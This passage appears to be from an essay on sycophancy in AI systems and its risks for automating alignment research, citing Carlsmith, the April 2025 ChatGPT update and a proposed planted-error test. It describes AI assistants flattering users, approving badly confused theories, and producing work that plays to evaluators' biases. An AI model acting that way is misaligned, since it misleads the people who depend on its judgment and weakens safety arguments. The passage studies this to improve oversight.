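One case does not show that alignment research in general is like this, especially since sycophancy became a standard example partly because it is easy to score. The case also does not show that safety researchers can count on such work being independent of commercial demand, since customers and the press affected how much of it OpenAI did.

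Carlsmith lists reducing sycophancy among the alignment tasks in which researchers can simply try to make a number go up. He worries most about conceptual research, such as deciding which dangers to plan for or whether an overall argument for a system's safety holds. People doing that research mostly have to think and argue, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement.

His essay also describes sycophancy as a way automated research can fail, since an AI researcher might produce work that plays to its evaluators' biases. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* similarly warns against training AI systems to produce what "looks like good alignment research" to human judges. The April 2025 update is a small-scale precedent in which ChatGPT's users took the place of the judges.

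This kind of sycophancy is much harder to measure than agreement about taxes. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay described asking a language model whether a theory was missing any key ideas. The commenter can usually check a gap that the model names, but has nothing to check if the model replies that the theory looks good. In the commenter's experience, the model sometimes gives that reply when the theory is badly confused. Carlsmith replied that other fields have similar trouble getting good suggestions from AI systems, so he did not see why alignment would be especially hard in this respect.

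His essay suggests a partial test: researchers could plant mistakes in a piece of conceptual work and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could adapt this to sycophancy by presenting the flawed work sometimes as a stranger's and sometimes as the user's. If the assistant caught 34 of 40 planted errors in the stranger's work and 22 in the user's, the difference would measure its deference. But the test covers only errors that someone knew how to plant, so it would not reveal whether the assistant overlooks mistakes that the whole field shares.

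Commercial demand could help reduce sycophancy. Carlsmith expects companies to work hard to evaluate AI work in biology, software and business strategy, because they cannot profitably automate work that they cannot evaluate. A drug company, for example, does not want an assistant that approves every hypothesis. If the market produces research assistants that disagree when they should, alignment researchers can use them too, and the profit motive behind them would be no reason not to.

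He also gives reasons not to rely on this. Companies might automate AI research first and solve the evaluation problems of other sciences too late to help. A company that wastes a training run because its assistant was too agreeable can also try again, but it may not get a second chance after an error in the argument for releasing a dangerous system.

Customers may therefore be satisfied with an assistant that isn't good enough for safety work. Suppose an assistant wrongly endorses 1% of the claims it reviews, which most businesses would accept. If an argument for releasing a system needs 50 such claims to be true, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one claim is false is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Bowkis and colleagues expect worse, because they think the errors in automated alignment research will be systematic, and that even correct results can lead to an overconfident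 conclusion when people combine them badly. They do not assume that the AI systems are trying to deceive anyone. An assistant slightly too willing to agree with its supervisors would cause some of these errors, and it might still score very well on today's sycophancy tests.
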